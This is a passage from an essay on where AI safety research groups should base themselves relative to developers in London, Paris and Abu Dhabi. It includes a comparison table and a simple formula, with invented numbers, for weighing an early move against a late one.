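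AI inspections require visits, but the inspectors don't have to live nearby. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, sends nuclear inspectors around the world from Vienna. AI inspections also require the consent of the owner and the host government, and no agreement yet gives inspectors a right to enter.

Researchers could also study people in the Gulf who use American models. In November 2026, the Abu Dhabi oil company ADNOC announced a partnership with OpenAI and G42. AI agents will help plan drilling, transport and sales. According to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026), ADNOC expects to make plans in hours that could otherwise take months, while specialists keep control of important decisions. A researcher could study whether those specialists notice the agents' mistakes when they have so much less time to check. She would need to spend at least part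 of the study in Abu Dhabi, where the specialists work.

### What makes a developer worth following

London, Paris and the Gulf suggest four conditions for moving safety work towards a developer.

| Place | Near the frontier? | Decisions taken there? | Open to outsiders? | Enough time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London (Google DeepMind) | Yes | Partly, since its parent is in California | Research partnership with the government's institute | Yes, sixteen years so far |
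| Paris (Mistral) | Not overall, perhaps in hacking | Yes | Weights for everyone, more for chosen partners | Depends on new compute |
| Abu Dhabi (TII, MBZUAI, G42) | No | Yes | Weights of many models | Doubtful |
| Gulf data centres | Only if tenants run frontier models there | No | Owner and tenant must both agree | Depends on war and construction |

A place can't make up for failing one condition by doing very well on another. Frontier models in Abu Dhabi are of little use to a researcher who has no say in how OpenAI runs them. TII can make all its decisions locally, but they won't determine what the most capable models do. Chinese developers are closer to the frontier than Mistral and make their own decisions, but outsiders have no established way to get access to their training records.

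Published weights satisfy part of the third condition, but they also weaken the case for moving. If Mistral gives everyone the final model, being near the company can only add access to its unreleased models, training records and staff. Before moving, a researcher should therefore ask whether Mistral would give her access to these.

### The price of moving early or late

Suppose a safety group produces one unit of useful work a year where it is now. In a new city, it would produce *u* a year while the local developer is behind, and *v* a year after the developer reaches the frontier. The developer gets there in *w* years, with probability *p*. A group that waits until then needs *L* years to hire people and gain the developer's trust, and it also produces *u* a year during that time. Moving early pays if

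*p* × *L* × (*v* − *u*) > *w* × (1 − *u*)

The left side is the expected gain from being ready when the developer catches up, and the right side is the work the group loses while it waits. The formula leaves out the cost of moving back if the developer never catches up.

With invented but plausible numbers (*w* = 3, *L* = 2, *u* = 0.6 and *v* = 2), the group should move early only if the developer has at least a 43% chance of reaching the frontier. If the group can do nearly all its usual work in the new city (*u* = 0.9), the required chance drops to about 14%. If *u* is 0.6 but the group could set up in six months instead of two years, it should wait even if it is sure the developer will succeed.

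Setup times vary widely. The British institute was testing models in its first year, while INESIA spent its first year agreeing on a plan. Britain created a well-funded new organisation, whereas France coordinated existing ones, which may explain much of the difference. University courses and doctoral programmes take even longer to set up, so they have to start early. Experienced evaluators who can fly in with their tests ready have little reason to move in advance.

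Waiting has a drawback that the formula leaves out, because a young company is still forming its habits. ARC Evals helped to shape Anthropic's safety policy in 2023, when the company was much smaller. Someone who joins Mistral after it has thousands of employees and a fixed way of releasing models may find it harder to change anything. But Anthropic's founders already shared many of ARC Evals' concerns, and Mensch plainly doesn't. Early contact might change his mind, or it might take up years of a good researcher's time without doing so.

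Most of London's independent organisations became important despite starting more than a decade after DeepMind, which suggests that a late start doesn't always rule out success. But AI advanced more slowly then. If progress has nearly doubled in speed, as METR found at Anthropic, a group that takes two years to set up would now miss about as much progress as one that took four years did before.

In Paris, it makes sense to start with people who already have good reasons to be there, such as teaching, advising the French government or testing open-weight models. They will get to know Mistral's staff, and they lose little if the company falls behind. Abu Dhabi has fewer such jobs, and the war puts staff in danger, which no estimate of research output takes into account. For now, a visiting post at MBZUAI or a study of how ADNOC supervises its agents would be better there than a permanent office.
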